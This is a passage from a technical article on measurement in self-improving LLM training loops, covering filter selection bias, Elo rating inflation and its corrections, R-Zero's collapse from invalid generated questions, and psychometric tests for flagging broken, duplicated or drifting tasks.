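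A stricter filter lets fewer unsuitable tasks through, but the observed pass rates of those that get through are further from their true rates. If the loop keeps tasks with three to seven passes in ten attempts, a task with a true pass rate of 0.10 gets through only 7% of the time, but when it does, its observed rate averages 0.32, an error of about 1.45 logits. Such tasks can still make up a large share of those kept if the generator writes mostly hard tasks. If 80% of candidates have a true rate of 0.10 and the rest have 0.50, about a quarter of the tasks kept are the hard ones.

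*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses the same error in systems that choose among proposed changes to themselves. Suppose a change makes the system worse by $e$, and the measurement of its effect has normal noise with standard deviation $e$. The measurement is right on average, but if the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the measurements of accepted changes overstate the true effect by an average of about $1.53e$.

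### Fresh rollouts and shrinkage

The simplest correction is to run eight new rollouts on each surviving task and estimate the pass rate from those alone. For the task above, the average estimate returns to 0.10, whereas pooling old and new rollouts gives 0.14. The new rollouts also reflect the learner's progress since the earlier results. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects prompts by their history and then checks them with the current model. In a case study on mathematics problems, most prompts that failed the check were relatively easy.

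Fresh results also become biased if the loop filters on them. Requiring a task to survive several filters in a row does not help, because it changes which tasks remain. A task with a true rate of 0.10 survives three rounds of the eight-rollout filter 18% of the time, compared with 98% for a task at 0.50. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found a similar effect in labels for hard prompts. Of 292 prompts that a pooled evaluation had placed below a pass-rate threshold, single training runs flagged 145 to 150, but a published rule that combined five runs returned only 74. The rule also excludes prompts that never earned a reward during training, which removed 218. Of these, 116 had at least one success in a later evaluation with 128 rollouts.

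Shrinkage needs no extra rollouts. It pulls each observed rate towards the average for the pool, by an amount that depends on how much the true rates vary. Suppose the pool's true pass rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has a mean of 0.10. After $x$ passes in eight, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + x}{10 + 8}.$$

For surviving tasks with a true rate of 0.10, the shrunken estimate averages 0.13 instead of 0.18, which halves the error in logits. Across all survivors, the observed rates average 0.21, while the true rates and the shrunken estimates both average 0.15. The estimates can still be far off for individual tasks. A rare task with a true rate of 0.50 gets an average estimate of 0.28, so a loop that shrinks its estimates may overlook good tasks in a poor pool.

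The loop should also store the results of the groups it drops. These results take as much computation to produce as the others, and without them a designer can't estimate the pool's average or fit an unbiased model later.

### The Elo update

The Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, estimates ability and difficulty while results are still coming in. In its educational form, a learner "plays" against a task. The Rasch model predicts a pass rate $\hat p$ from their current ratings. After a result $x$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the ratings become

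$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + K(x - \hat p), \qquad b \leftarrow b - K(x - \hat p).$$

The constant $K$ sets the step size. If both ratings start at 0 and $K = 0.25$, a pass raises the learner's rating to 0.125 and lowers the task's to −0.125. With a larger $K$, the ratings follow real changes faster but are noisier.

Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, simulated this system with 200 learners, 50 items and $K = 0.25$. The true abilities and difficulties never changed. All ratings started at zero, and the program used the current ratings to choose items that learners would pass about half the time. The variance of the ratings should have levelled off at its true value, but it passed that value after about a fifth of the run and kept rising.

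Math Garden, an online arithmetic practice system for Dutch schoolchildren, uses Elo ratings and showed a similar trend. Hofman and colleagues plotted the weekly standard deviation of the item ratings in its subtraction game from January 2013 to September 2017, and it rose over the period. In *Keeping Elo alive*, Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025) put the rise at only about 3% over four years, though they describe the ratings as abilities. They suggest that practical systems often update item ratings in very small steps, which leaves them almost fixed.

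This inflation preserves the ranking of learners and items, as Hofman and colleagues point out, so the system can still choose reasonable items. But it makes comparisons over time unreliable, because a gap of one logit this year may represent a smaller difference in ability than it did last year. Inflation can also affect which tasks a loop chooses. If ratings have stretched by 20%, a request for a 30% pass rate produces tasks that the learner passes 33% of the time. A request for 50% is unaffected, because it calls for tasks whose rating equals the learner's.

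### Why the ratings spread

Bolsinova and colleagues separated the possible causes by simulating 1,000 learners and 200 items in four versions of the system.

| Item ratings | Items chosen at random | Items chosen by current ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at true values | Ratings settle | Ratings settle |
| Updated after each response | Ratings settle | Ratings keep spreading |

The spread of the ratings inflated only when the simulation both updated the item ratings and chose items adaptively. It grew faster with a larger $K$, and fastest when the target pass rate was one half. When the simulation chose items by their true difficulties and the learners' true abilities, the inflation disappeared, although strong learners still received hard items. The inflation therefore occurs because the choice of items depends on the current errors in the ratings.

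Adaptive selection pushes ratings apart. Most items are too easy for a learner whose ability is well above the average item difficulty, but an item whose rating is too high by chance can look suitable. The learner therefore gets overrated items more often than underrated ones, passes more of them than the ratings predict, and gains points. Hard items also gain points, because they are matched too often with overrated learners, who fail more than predicted. Weak learners and easy items lose points through the same process in reverse. The effect gets stronger as the ratings move apart.

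Fixing the item difficulties prevents this, which is a reason to calibrate tasks with a panel before the loop uses them. In the simulation with fixed difficulties and adaptive selection, the ability ratings had almost no bias at a target of one half, even though that target causes the most inflation when difficulties are updated. The bias grew as the target moved away from one half.

### When learners take points from tasks

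Inflation changes the unit of the scale, and learning can also move its origin, because every point that a learner gains in an Elo update comes from an item. *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025) describes this in one of the games on the platform that includes Math Garden. Over two years, the average item rating fell from 5 to −4 as children improved. One child's rating fell along with the items, so the child seemed to be getting worse.

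The size of this shift depends on the numbers of learners and items. If each of $M$ learners improves by $g$ logits and the ratings of $N$ items have time to settle, keeping the total constant gives

$$\text{change in learner ratings} = \frac{gN}{M+N}, \qquad \text{change in item ratings} = -\frac{gM}{M+N}.$$

With 10,000 learners and 500 items, about 95% of the progress appears as a fall in item ratings. With one learner and 1,000 tasks, only 0.1% does. (The calculation assumes equal step sizes and that nobody enters or leaves.)

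Vermeiren and colleagues stopped the shift by updating items in pairs. If a child does better than expected on one item and worse than expected on the next, or the reverse, one item's rating rises and the other's falls by the same amount. Other responses don't change the item ratings. This keeps the average item rating constant, but only about 35% of responses update any item.

### Two parallel chains

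The link between rating errors and task choice causes the spread, and pairing items doesn't remove it. Using old ratings to choose tasks would weaken that link, but Elo ratings change so slowly that Bolsinova and colleagues often had to go back more than 100 responses to find independent ratings. Over that many responses, a real learner may have changed.

One way to reduce this distortion is to give every learner and every item two ratings. Odd-numbered responses update one set of ratings, and even-numbered responses update the other. The system chooses each item using the set that the response won't update. An item may be chosen because its rating in one set is too high, but the response then updates its rating in the other set, where the error is independent. Learners need two ratings as well as items, because a single learner rating would link the errors in the two sets.

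In simulation, the ratings stopped spreading and settled near the true values, with a small outward bias averaging 0.072 logits. The correlation between the two sets of ratings also measures reliability, which ordinary Elo has no way to do. The main drawback is that the ratings took about 512 responses on average to settle, roughly five times as many as ordinary Elo with randomly chosen items.

### Urnings

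Urnings, a rating system that Hofman and colleagues also describe, replaces each rating with an urn of green and red marbles. A learner of ability $\theta$ has a true green share of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and an item's share depends on its difficulty in the same way. To simulate an attempt, the program repeatedly draws one marble from each urn until the colours differ. If the learner's marble is then green, the simulated result is a pass. The chance of a pass equals the chance under the Rasch model.

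After a real attempt, the program compares the result with a simulated one. If they agree, nothing changes. If the learner really passed but failed in the simulation, the program proposes replacing a red marble with a green one in the learner's urn and doing the opposite in the item's. If the learner's urn has 30 green marbles out of 60, this swap would raise the learner's rating by 0.07 logits. Larger urns make ratings steadier but slower to reflect real changes.

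The program then accepts the proposed change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; A\,\frac{m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the chance that the system would match this learner with this item, calculated from the ratings before and after the change. The factor $A$ depends on the marble counts and keeps the two urns from influencing each other. If $A = 1$ and the change would reduce the chance of the match from 2% to 1.5%, the program accepts it 75% of the time. Rejecting some changes cancels the effect of adaptive choice.

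*Urnings* (Bolsinova, Maris and colleagues, 2021) proves that the ratings settle into a known distribution when abilities stay constant, which supplies the standard errors that Elo lacks. In a simulation of 1,000 players over 100 million games, the ratings stayed within the expected range of error when the acceptance step was used. Without the ratio of matching probabilities, the system overrated strong players and underrated weak ones. The method discards some observations and works only if the designer knows the exact probability of every match. Hofman and colleagues could not apply the correction to past data from Math Garden because it had used Elo ratings to choose items.

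A core set of items can keep the scale fixed as new items enter and old ones leave. The program keeps the total number of green marbles in this set constant. When one core item gains a green marble, another core item, chosen at random, loses one. Core items can still become easier or harder relative to each other. In a training loop, anchor tasks could serve as the core set, but if they leaked into the training data, they would all become easier for the learner at once, and the system would record the change as a gain in ability.

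### One learner and constantly new tasks

The bias from pass-rate filters applies to any training loop that uses them, since it follows from the arithmetic of small samples. Rating inflation is harder to predict because the simulations used hundreds of learners who returned to a fixed set of items, whereas a self-generating loop has one learner and may use each task only once. No study discussed here tests parallel chains or Urnings in such a loop.

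A simple calculation suggests that some inflation would remain. Suppose that new tasks have true difficulties with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 logit, and that their estimates contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.7. The learner's true ability and initial rating are both 2, and the loop chooses tasks whose estimated difficulty matches the rating. The first tasks chosen have a true average difficulty of $2/1.49 = 1.34$, because the selection favours overestimates. The learner passes about 65% of them instead of the expected 50%, so an Elo update raises the rating and the loop chooses harder tasks. The rating stops rising only when the chosen tasks have a true average difficulty of 2, which happens at a rating of $2 \times 1.49 = 2.98$.

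In this example the error is bounded, and the designer can remove it by shrinking the estimates. Dividing every estimated difficulty by 1.49 before choosing tasks makes the chosen tasks' true average difficulty match the learner's ability. But the designer needs to know how noisy the estimates are, and the noise can change as the generator changes. The calculation also assumes that the pool's average difficulty stays the same. If each round's estimates start from the learner's inflated rating, errors could carry over from one round to the next.

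Urnings is hard to apply here because its acceptance ratio depends on the probability of selecting each task, and a language model that writes tasks for a requested rating has no simple probability of producing a particular one. A designer could have the model write several candidates and then choose one at random with known probabilities. The ratio could then be computed for that choice, but not for the earlier step, in which the learner's rating influenced what the model wrote. Eight rollouts are also too few for a new task's urn to settle, so the method is better suited to tasks that stay in use than to tasks the loop soon discards.

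Hofman and colleagues note that more elaborate trackers such as Glicko and TrueSkill, which track uncertainty with normal distributions much as FADE does, don't correct for adaptive choice either. A safer approach is to save every response, including those from dropped groups, and periodically fit an IRT model with priors to all of them. If the loop's choices depended only on responses included in the fit, those choices don't bias a correctly specified model. The fit still needs enough overlap between checkpoints to connect their scales.

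A single scale may also be wrong for the tasks. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2025) prove in *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system* that Elo ratings depend on who plays whom when no single ranking of skill explains who tends to beat whom. A learner that is strong in algebra and weak in geometry could therefore lose rating points just because its generator started writing more geometry tasks.

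### Checks to run

A designer can measure selection bias by splitting each group of eight rollouts in half. Four rollouts decide whether the loop keeps the task, and the other four estimate its pass rate. The bias is the average gap between the two halves across the kept tasks. For the task with a true rate of 0.10, the deciding half would average 0.29 when the task is kept, and the other half would average 0.10. For tasks that the learner attempts repeatedly, the designer can keep two sets of ratings and use each set to choose tasks for the other, as in parallel Elo. A low correlation between the sets shows that the ratings are too noisy to guide selection.

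Some rollouts should go to tasks that the selection rule didn't choose. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration*, simulated the calibration of 180 new items without anchors. When each item tested a single skill, choosing every item adaptively left some with few responses and made the difficulty estimates worse. Choosing items randomly at first and adaptively afterward improved the estimates. When items combined several skills, adaptive choice generally helped. GRESO, a prompt-selection method that Sha and colleagues describe, gives prompts that it predicts will be uninformative some chance of being tried.

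In a training loop, about 100 randomly chosen tasks with eight rollouts each would be a reasonable sample. The designer compares predicted and observed pass rates for these tasks, then does the same for the selected tasks using fresh rollouts. If predictions for individual tasks are typically off by 0.15, the average error across 100 tasks has a standard error of about 0.02, so an average error of 0.05 would be detectable. If predictions are accurate for the random tasks but too low for the selected ones, the loop is choosing tasks whose difficulty it has overestimated.

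The designer also needs to monitor the spread of the ratings over time, preferably with saved checkpoints, because their abilities can't change. A wider spread among new tasks may be real, since the generator may have started to write both easier and harder ones. The loop can select the checkpoints and update their ratings as usual, and the designer can plot the standard deviation of those ratings after each round. A steady rise means that the scale is stretching, while a shift of all the ratings in the same direction means that the scale's origin has moved.

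Before training starts, the designer can also run the loop's selection and rating code on simulated learners of constant ability and tasks of known difficulty. Any lasting trend in the ratings after they settle then comes from the code, not from learning.

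## Detecting invalid, repeated and drifting tasks

Fresh rollouts correct a task's measured pass rate, but they can't fix a task that has no right answer or is one of many variants of the same exercise. A generator rewarded for the learner's uncertainty can produce many tasks of both kinds. In R-Zero, such tasks accumulated over successive rounds, and the model ended up worse than it started.

### How R-Zero collapsed

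In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to a peak of 49.10 in round three. By round ten it had fallen to 34.60, which is 11.57 points below the base model.

To find out why, they randomly sampled 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged a question valid if it was complete, consistent and had only one checkable answer. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. In a larger collection of 1,317 invalid questions, the most common faults were contradictory conditions (29%), no solution (27%), ambiguity (24%) and missing information (14%).

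R-Zero's agreement filter made the problem worse. Only 27.64% of the round-five questions that passed it were valid. The two round-five figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass. An invalid question often splits the learner's answers, and the filter selects for split answers. The filter removes questions with very low agreement, but many invalid questions evidently produce moderate agreement.

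Li and colleagues then tested whether invalid questions harm training. They trained the base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while changing their topic and difficulty as little as possible. The benchmark average was 49.91 after training on the repaired set and 46.54 after training on the original set, which was barely above the base model. Part of that difference may come from having a much stronger model edit 40% of the questions. Training on the 766 valid questions alone would have settled this.

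Repetition grew as well. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from round five, three types of exercise made up 59.5%. R-Zero's repetition penalty, which relies on shared wording, split the most common type into 22 groups, so each question received only a small part of the penalty it should have.

By round ten, the share of valid questions before filtering had recovered slightly, to 49.0%. But the learner's majority answer was correct on only 2.06% of the valid questions, so even a perfect filter for invalid questions would have left the learner training on mostly wrong answers.

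### The R-Quest remedy

R-Quest, the method that Li and colleagues propose, keeps R-Zero's alternating loop and adds a check for validity and another for novelty.

The learner itself judges whether questions are valid. Before the loop, it trains for 15 steps on 1,943 questions from R-Zero that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled as valid or invalid. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, and $-0.5$ for rejecting a valid question. During the loop, the learner judges each new question nine times. If the share $u$ of "invalid" judgments is more than half, the question stays out of training and the generator receives a negative reward of $\tfrac12 - u$.

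A frozen copy of the base model judges novelty. It compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch. If any of the eight is the same exercise with different numbers or wording, the generator earns nothing for the question. A question whose type makes up a share $q$ of the batch therefore passes with a probability of about

$$(1-q)^8,$$

which is 43% for a type with a 10% share and 6% for one with a 30% share. A question that passes both checks earns the smaller of $s$ and $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of the learner's answers that agree.

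After ten rounds, R-Quest's model scored 51.92, 5.75 points above the base model. From round four on, between 94.5% and 97.5% of its questions were valid. GPT-5.6-Sol measured these shares and also labelled the initial training examples, so the shares may be somewhat too high, but the benchmark scores don't depend on its judgments. The validity check mattered more than the novelty check. Without the validity check, the model still collapsed in later rounds, whereas without the novelty check it declined only mildly and stayed above the base model. Comparing each question with sixteen others instead of eight increased variety but lowered the scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

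The learner often judges valid questions to be invalid. By round ten it rejected 86.36% of the invalid questions in a held-out set, but its balanced accuracy was 72.93%, which implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. A training loop can tolerate this error rate because the generator can easily write replacements, but the same rate would make a set of anchor tasks unusable.

### Checking tasks by running them

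For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which the generator writes a short Python function with an input, and the learner predicts what the program will print. The admission check runs each program twice and admits the task to training only if the program finishes without error and prints the same output both times. With the check off, every response in the right format enters training.

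They also varied the rewards. They rewarded the learner either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other rollouts on the same task. They rewarded the generator more when the learner failed, where failure meant missing either the true output or the output the generator had claimed. The table gives the final accuracy for the seven combinations they ran. The last column comes from a parallel experiment in an invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid program produces a single integer.

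| Admission check | Learner's reward | Generator's reward | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
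| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model's starting score was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the invented language. In Python, every run with the check learned, while the rest collapsed. Rewarding the learner for the true output didn't prevent the collapse, because the training pool filled with programs whose output could change between executions. The invented language rules out such programs, and learners rewarded for the true output there stayed near their starting score even without the check. Pu and colleagues conclude that the check matters more than the reward, which holds for Python but less clearly for an environment that already excludes ambiguous tasks. The gains in the invented language are also small relative to the standard error of each score, which is about 0.04 with 150 test programs.

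Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy. Without the check, learners trained on agreement reached a gap of almost 1.0 within about 200 steps, meaning that their rollouts nearly always agreed and were almost never right. This collapse came sooner when the generator's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues suggest that the generator then wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the learner's rollouts to agree on the same wrong answer.

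They then let a fraction of the failed programs through. With 5% admitted, the gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on output prediction fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. With 40% admitted, that accuracy was 0.004, but a broader average that included other coding tasks was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A designer who watched only the broader average would have missed the collapse, but the wider gap was already a warning sign at 5%, the lowest rate they tried.

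Late in training, fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs entered the pool and learning stalled, but loosening the check made the results worse. The check can't be applied to mathematical word problems, because an interpreter can't run them. For such tasks, a designer might try to identify bad ones from the table of passes and failures.

### Low or negative discrimination

Stronger models should pass a sound task more often than weaker ones. A task with no right answer, a wrong answer key or a faulty checker often breaks this pattern. Suppose four checkpoints of known ability attempt two tasks. The sound task has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$.

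| Ability of checkpoint | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the sound task | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Pass rate on the broken task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both tasks have an average pass rate of one half and the same fitted Rasch difficulty, so a filter on difficulty treats them alike. They differ in discrimination, the slope of the logit against ability. With $n$ rollouts per checkpoint, the slope's standard error is

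$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2}},$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average ability, weighted by $p_i(1-p_i)$. With eight rollouts each, this is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, for the broken task and 0.40 for the sound one. Flagging every task with an estimated slope below 0.5 would catch about 93% of such broken tasks and about 7% of the sound ones. The test needs checkpoints that are well spread in ability. If their abilities were 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, the standard error for the broken task would be about 0.95, and the two tasks would be hard to tell apart.

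Psychometricians also use the item-rest correlation, which requires no fitted model. For task $j$ it is

$$r_j = \operatorname{corr}(X_j,\; S - X_j),$$

where $X_j$ holds the models' results on the task and $S$ their total scores. Under the Rasch model it should be positive for every task, apart from sampling error. A negative value often means that the answer key is wrong, so that stronger models fail because they are right.

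Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) tested such statistics on fixed benchmarks in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*. They measured how often each statistic ranks a known bad question as more suspicious than a good one on high-school mathematics, GSM8K (a set of school word problems) and five subjects from MMLU. The two-parameter discrimination did so 71%, 87% and 84% of the time, and the item-rest correlation 79%, 87% and 87%. Their own statistic scored 91%, 87% and 86%. It measures how well results on one question predict results on another, provided that a better result on the first never lowers the prediction for the second. Difficulty alone reached 67% to 76%, so a good part of the signal is that models fail bad questions more often.

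In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by how poorly results on each question correlated with results on the others, then had people inspect the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. Some flaws were in the checker, which in one case accepted "$7" as a price in dollars but rejected "$7.00". The share of flagged questions with real flaws rose with the number and variety of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

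A training loop rarely has so many models, though repeated rollouts partly make up for this by giving a precise pass rate for each one. These statistics also compare a task with the rest of the set, which is unreliable when most of the set is invalid. After R-Zero's filter, 72% of the round-five questions were invalid, so a total score based on them would mean very little. The designer should therefore estimate each model's ability from anchor tasks with verified answers and test new tasks against those abilities.

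### Misfit

Fit statistics compare each response with the pass rate that the model predicted. With $x$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the two usual ones for a task with $N$ responses are

$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-p)^2}{\sum p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum\frac{(x-p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Outfit gives more weight to unexpected results, such as a weak model's success on a hard task. In the example, the Rasch model predicts the same pass rates for both tasks, and these match the sound task's rates. The broken task has an expected infit of 1.60 and outfit of 1.74, while chance would move a sound task's outfit by only about 0.2. Misfit also reveals irregular tasks whose overall slope is normal, such as one that the second-weakest checkpoint passes and a stronger one fails.

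A value well below 1 means that results follow ability more closely than the model predicts. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a test for students, treats such a value as a possible sign that an item depends on other items.

In a test by Hardy and colleagues with 50 models and 200 questions at a time, infit and outfit did badly. Among more than a hundred statistics, two-parameter discrimination had an average rank of 19, while the basic infit and outfit values had average ranks between 80 and 106. One likely reason is that these values came from two- and three-parameter models, which can fit a flat task well by giving it a discrimination of zero, leaving no misfit to detect. Designers who want to use fit statistics to flag bad tasks should calculate them from a Rasch model or look at discrimination directly.

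### False alarms over thousands of tasks

A test that is accurate on individual tasks can produce mostly false alarms when few tasks are broken. R-Zero generates 8,000 questions per round. If one in ten is broken in the way described above, flagging tasks with slopes below 0.5 will flag about 744 broken tasks and 504 sound ones. If only one in a hundred is broken, it will flag about 74 broken tasks and 554 sound ones, so nearly nine in ten flags will be wrong.

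A stricter threshold that flags only negative slopes would catch a little under half of the broken tasks and wrongly flag fewer than one sound task in a thousand. If 1% of tasks are broken, that gives about 37 correct flags and 7 false ones. The loose threshold may still be better for training tasks, since losing a few hundred sound questions does little harm. The strict one suits anchors and any review by people, whose time is limited.

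The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the threshold from the batch itself. The designer gives each of $m$ tasks a p-value, the probability that a sound task would look at least this suspicious by chance, and sorts them from smallest to largest. The procedure flags the first $k$ tasks, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q.$$

If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below $q$. With $q = 0.05$ and 8,000 tasks like those in the example, it would find about 60% of the broken tasks if one in ten were broken, but only about 25% if one in a hundred were.

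These figures assume that every sound task has a discrimination of 1. In practice, discrimination varies between sound tasks, and a threshold of 0.5 flags about half of those whose true discrimination is 0.5. A flag is therefore a reason to inspect a task. Residuals from text-based predictions can help decide which flagged tasks to inspect first.

### Dependence between near-duplicates

Near-duplicates violate local independence, because a model that happens to know the trick passes both, whatever its ability. Yen's $Q_3$ statistic measures the violation. For each model $i$ and task $j$, it takes the residual $d_{ij} = x_{ij} - p_{ij}$, the observed result minus the predicted pass rate, and computes

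$$Q_{3,jk} = \operatorname{corr}_i(d_{ij},\, d_{ik})$$

across models. If ten repeated rollouts on a task are available, their pass rate takes the place of $x$.

Analysts often investigate pairs above 0.2. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* found about 1% of question pairs above that level in the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks and 0.2% in GSM8K, and suggests shared templates or topics as the likely cause. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets its threshold by simulating data that satisfy local independence, repeating the whole analysis on them, and taking the value that 5% of the simulated pairs exceed.

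Estimating $Q_3$ requires many models. With 100 models, about 5% of unrelated task pairs have a $Q_3$ more than 0.2 from zero, and more than half do with only ten. Extra rollouts don't solve this, because a frozen model's attempts at one task are independent of its attempts at another, and the correlation exists only across models. A batch of 8,000 tasks also has 32 million pairs, so a threshold that flags 1% of them returns 320,000.

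A low value doesn't prove independence either. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies the statistic to university courses, calls it a necessary but not sufficient test.

For a training loop, it is more practical to search for duplicates in the questions themselves, as R-Quest does, and save $Q_3$ for pairs of anchors that look alike. It is also useful to measure the variety of the whole batch. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) do this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. When DeepSeek-V4 wrote 1,000 queries without any examples to start from, the score was only 12. Yu and colleagues warn that benchmark results don't change immediately when topics narrow, so a designer has to measure the narrowing separately. But the Vendi score depends on a similarity measure, and one that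 reacts mainly to wording could miss the same duplicates that R-Zero's penalty missed.

Undetected duplicates also make ability estimates look more precise than they are. If a hundred variants of one exercise have residuals that correlate at 0.3, they provide only about as much information about ability as three independent tasks.

### Difficulty that shifts between calibrations

Item parameter drift is a change in a task's difficulty relative to other tasks from one calibration to the next. To test an anchor $j$, the designer first subtracts the average shift $m$ of the other anchors, which removes any movement of the scale's origin, and then calculates

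$$z_j = \frac{\hat b_{j,2} - \hat b_{j,1} - m}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{j,1}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{j,2}^2}}.$$

With ten models and eight rollouts per model, a task's estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.29 logits, and the difference between two calibrations has a standard error of about 0.41. A single anchor must therefore shift by 0.8 logits to be significant at the usual 5% level, and about ten of 200 stable anchors will do so by chance. If hard anchors seem to get harder and easy ones easier, the likely cause is a stretched scale rather than faulty anchors.

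Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied a test of this kind to about 100 language models that answered the same questions in different languages. They used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, calculated the corrected shift for the others, and controlled false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Across eleven languages, the difficulty rankings of school mathematics questions agreed moderately, with a concordance of 0.54, where 1 means identical order. Discrimination rankings agreed much less, at 0.19. A change in a task's estimated discrimination between calibrations is therefore weak evidence that the task has changed. Choosing anchors by their stability can also hide a shift that affects most tasks, so a training loop should use anchors chosen in advance.

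Frozen checkpoints help to locate the cause. If they start to do better or worse on an anchor, something in the measurement has changed, such as the prompt, the length limit or the checker. To test the checker alone, the designer can have it re-mark saved answers whose marks people have verified. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses this approach for language models that act as judges. It mixes human-labelled items into the stream at regular intervals. The items and their labels stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the judge.

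The designer must know how much results vary when nothing has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly collected responses from the same models. The typical model disagreed with its earlier results on 2.8% of items when scored by a stable automatic judge, and on 25% when scored by a judge that compared answers by similarity to a reference. One model, still available under the same name, disagreed with its results from two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with 2.0% expected by chance. A panel that includes models run by other companies can therefore change without notice, which is a reason to prefer models whose weights the designer holds.

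### Tasks that favour one group of models

Differential item functioning means that a task is easier for one group than for another group of the same ability. The Rasch model can include it as an extra term:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j + \delta_j g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is 1 for models in one group and 0 for the others, and $\delta_j$ is the advantage in logits. In a training loop, the useful comparison is between the learner's checkpoints and unrelated models. If an anchor has leaked into the training data, recent checkpoints will do better on it than their ability predicts, and unrelated models won't. Many generated tasks with a positive $\delta$ for the checkpoints would suggest that the learner has adapted to its generator's style of question.

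The test needs several models in each group, some overlap in ability between the groups, and anchors that favour neither. It can also flag a steep task as unfair. Suppose a task has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and the two groups have abilities 0 and 2. Their logits on the task are −2 and +2, a difference of 4, where the Rasch model predicts 2. The fit would show an advantage of 2 logits for the stronger group, although $a$ and $b$ are the same for both groups.

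*CurveShift* (2026) faces this problem in testing whether newer AI models do better on hard tasks than their overall ability predicts. It fixes the discrimination of the hard tasks at a chosen value, then estimates the newer models' remaining advantage. A loop can avoid much of the problem by including unrelated models with the same ability as the recent checkpoints, because a difference in discrimination doesn't affect comparisons between models of equal ability.

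### When the answer key is a vote

All the statistics based on passes and failures assume that a pass is a correct answer, but in loops like R-Zero, a pass only means that the answer matches the learner's majority vote.

Suppose a question leaves out a necessary condition, and one guess about the missing condition leads to the answer 12. The learner makes that guess more often as training proceeds, and its four checkpoints answer 12 in 18%, 38%, 62% and 82% of their rollouts. The latest checkpoint's majority vote makes 12 the pseudo-label. The results are then identical to those of the sound task in the earlier example, with a discrimination of 1 and good fit. The designer cannot distinguish the two questions using any statistic computed from those passes and failures, even by adding more rollouts.

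Pu and colleagues measured this pattern as a gap of almost 1.0 between agreement and accuracy. Milder forms are common. *Learning What to Practice* compared pseudo-labels with human-verified answers and found that, in a loop without the paper's improvements, pseudo-label accuracy fell from 83% after round one to 65% after round five. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a fall from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar loop for questions about images. In *AERO* (2026), only 35.06% of majority-vote labels were correct by the last of five rounds.

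*Learning What to Practice* keeps a question only if the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next one. This removes questions whose labels might change if the rollouts were sampled again. Training with this rule raised pseudo-label accuracy after round five from 72% to 75%. The rule does not remove questions where nearly all rollouts give the same wrong answer.

Unrelated models provide a partial outside check. When they answer the question that is missing a condition, the stronger ones may disagree with the learner's answer of 12, which would make the task's discrimination across the panel low or negative. But models often share mistakes, so the panel may make the same guess as the learner and confirm the wrong answer.

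Measuring discrimination, misfit and differential item functioning on generated tasks therefore requires answers from outside the learner, either from a program, a stronger model or a person. Drift tests need verified answers for the anchors, which the designer can prepare once. Searching for duplicates and running a program twice don't require an answer key, but someone should still check a sample of what these checks accept and reject.

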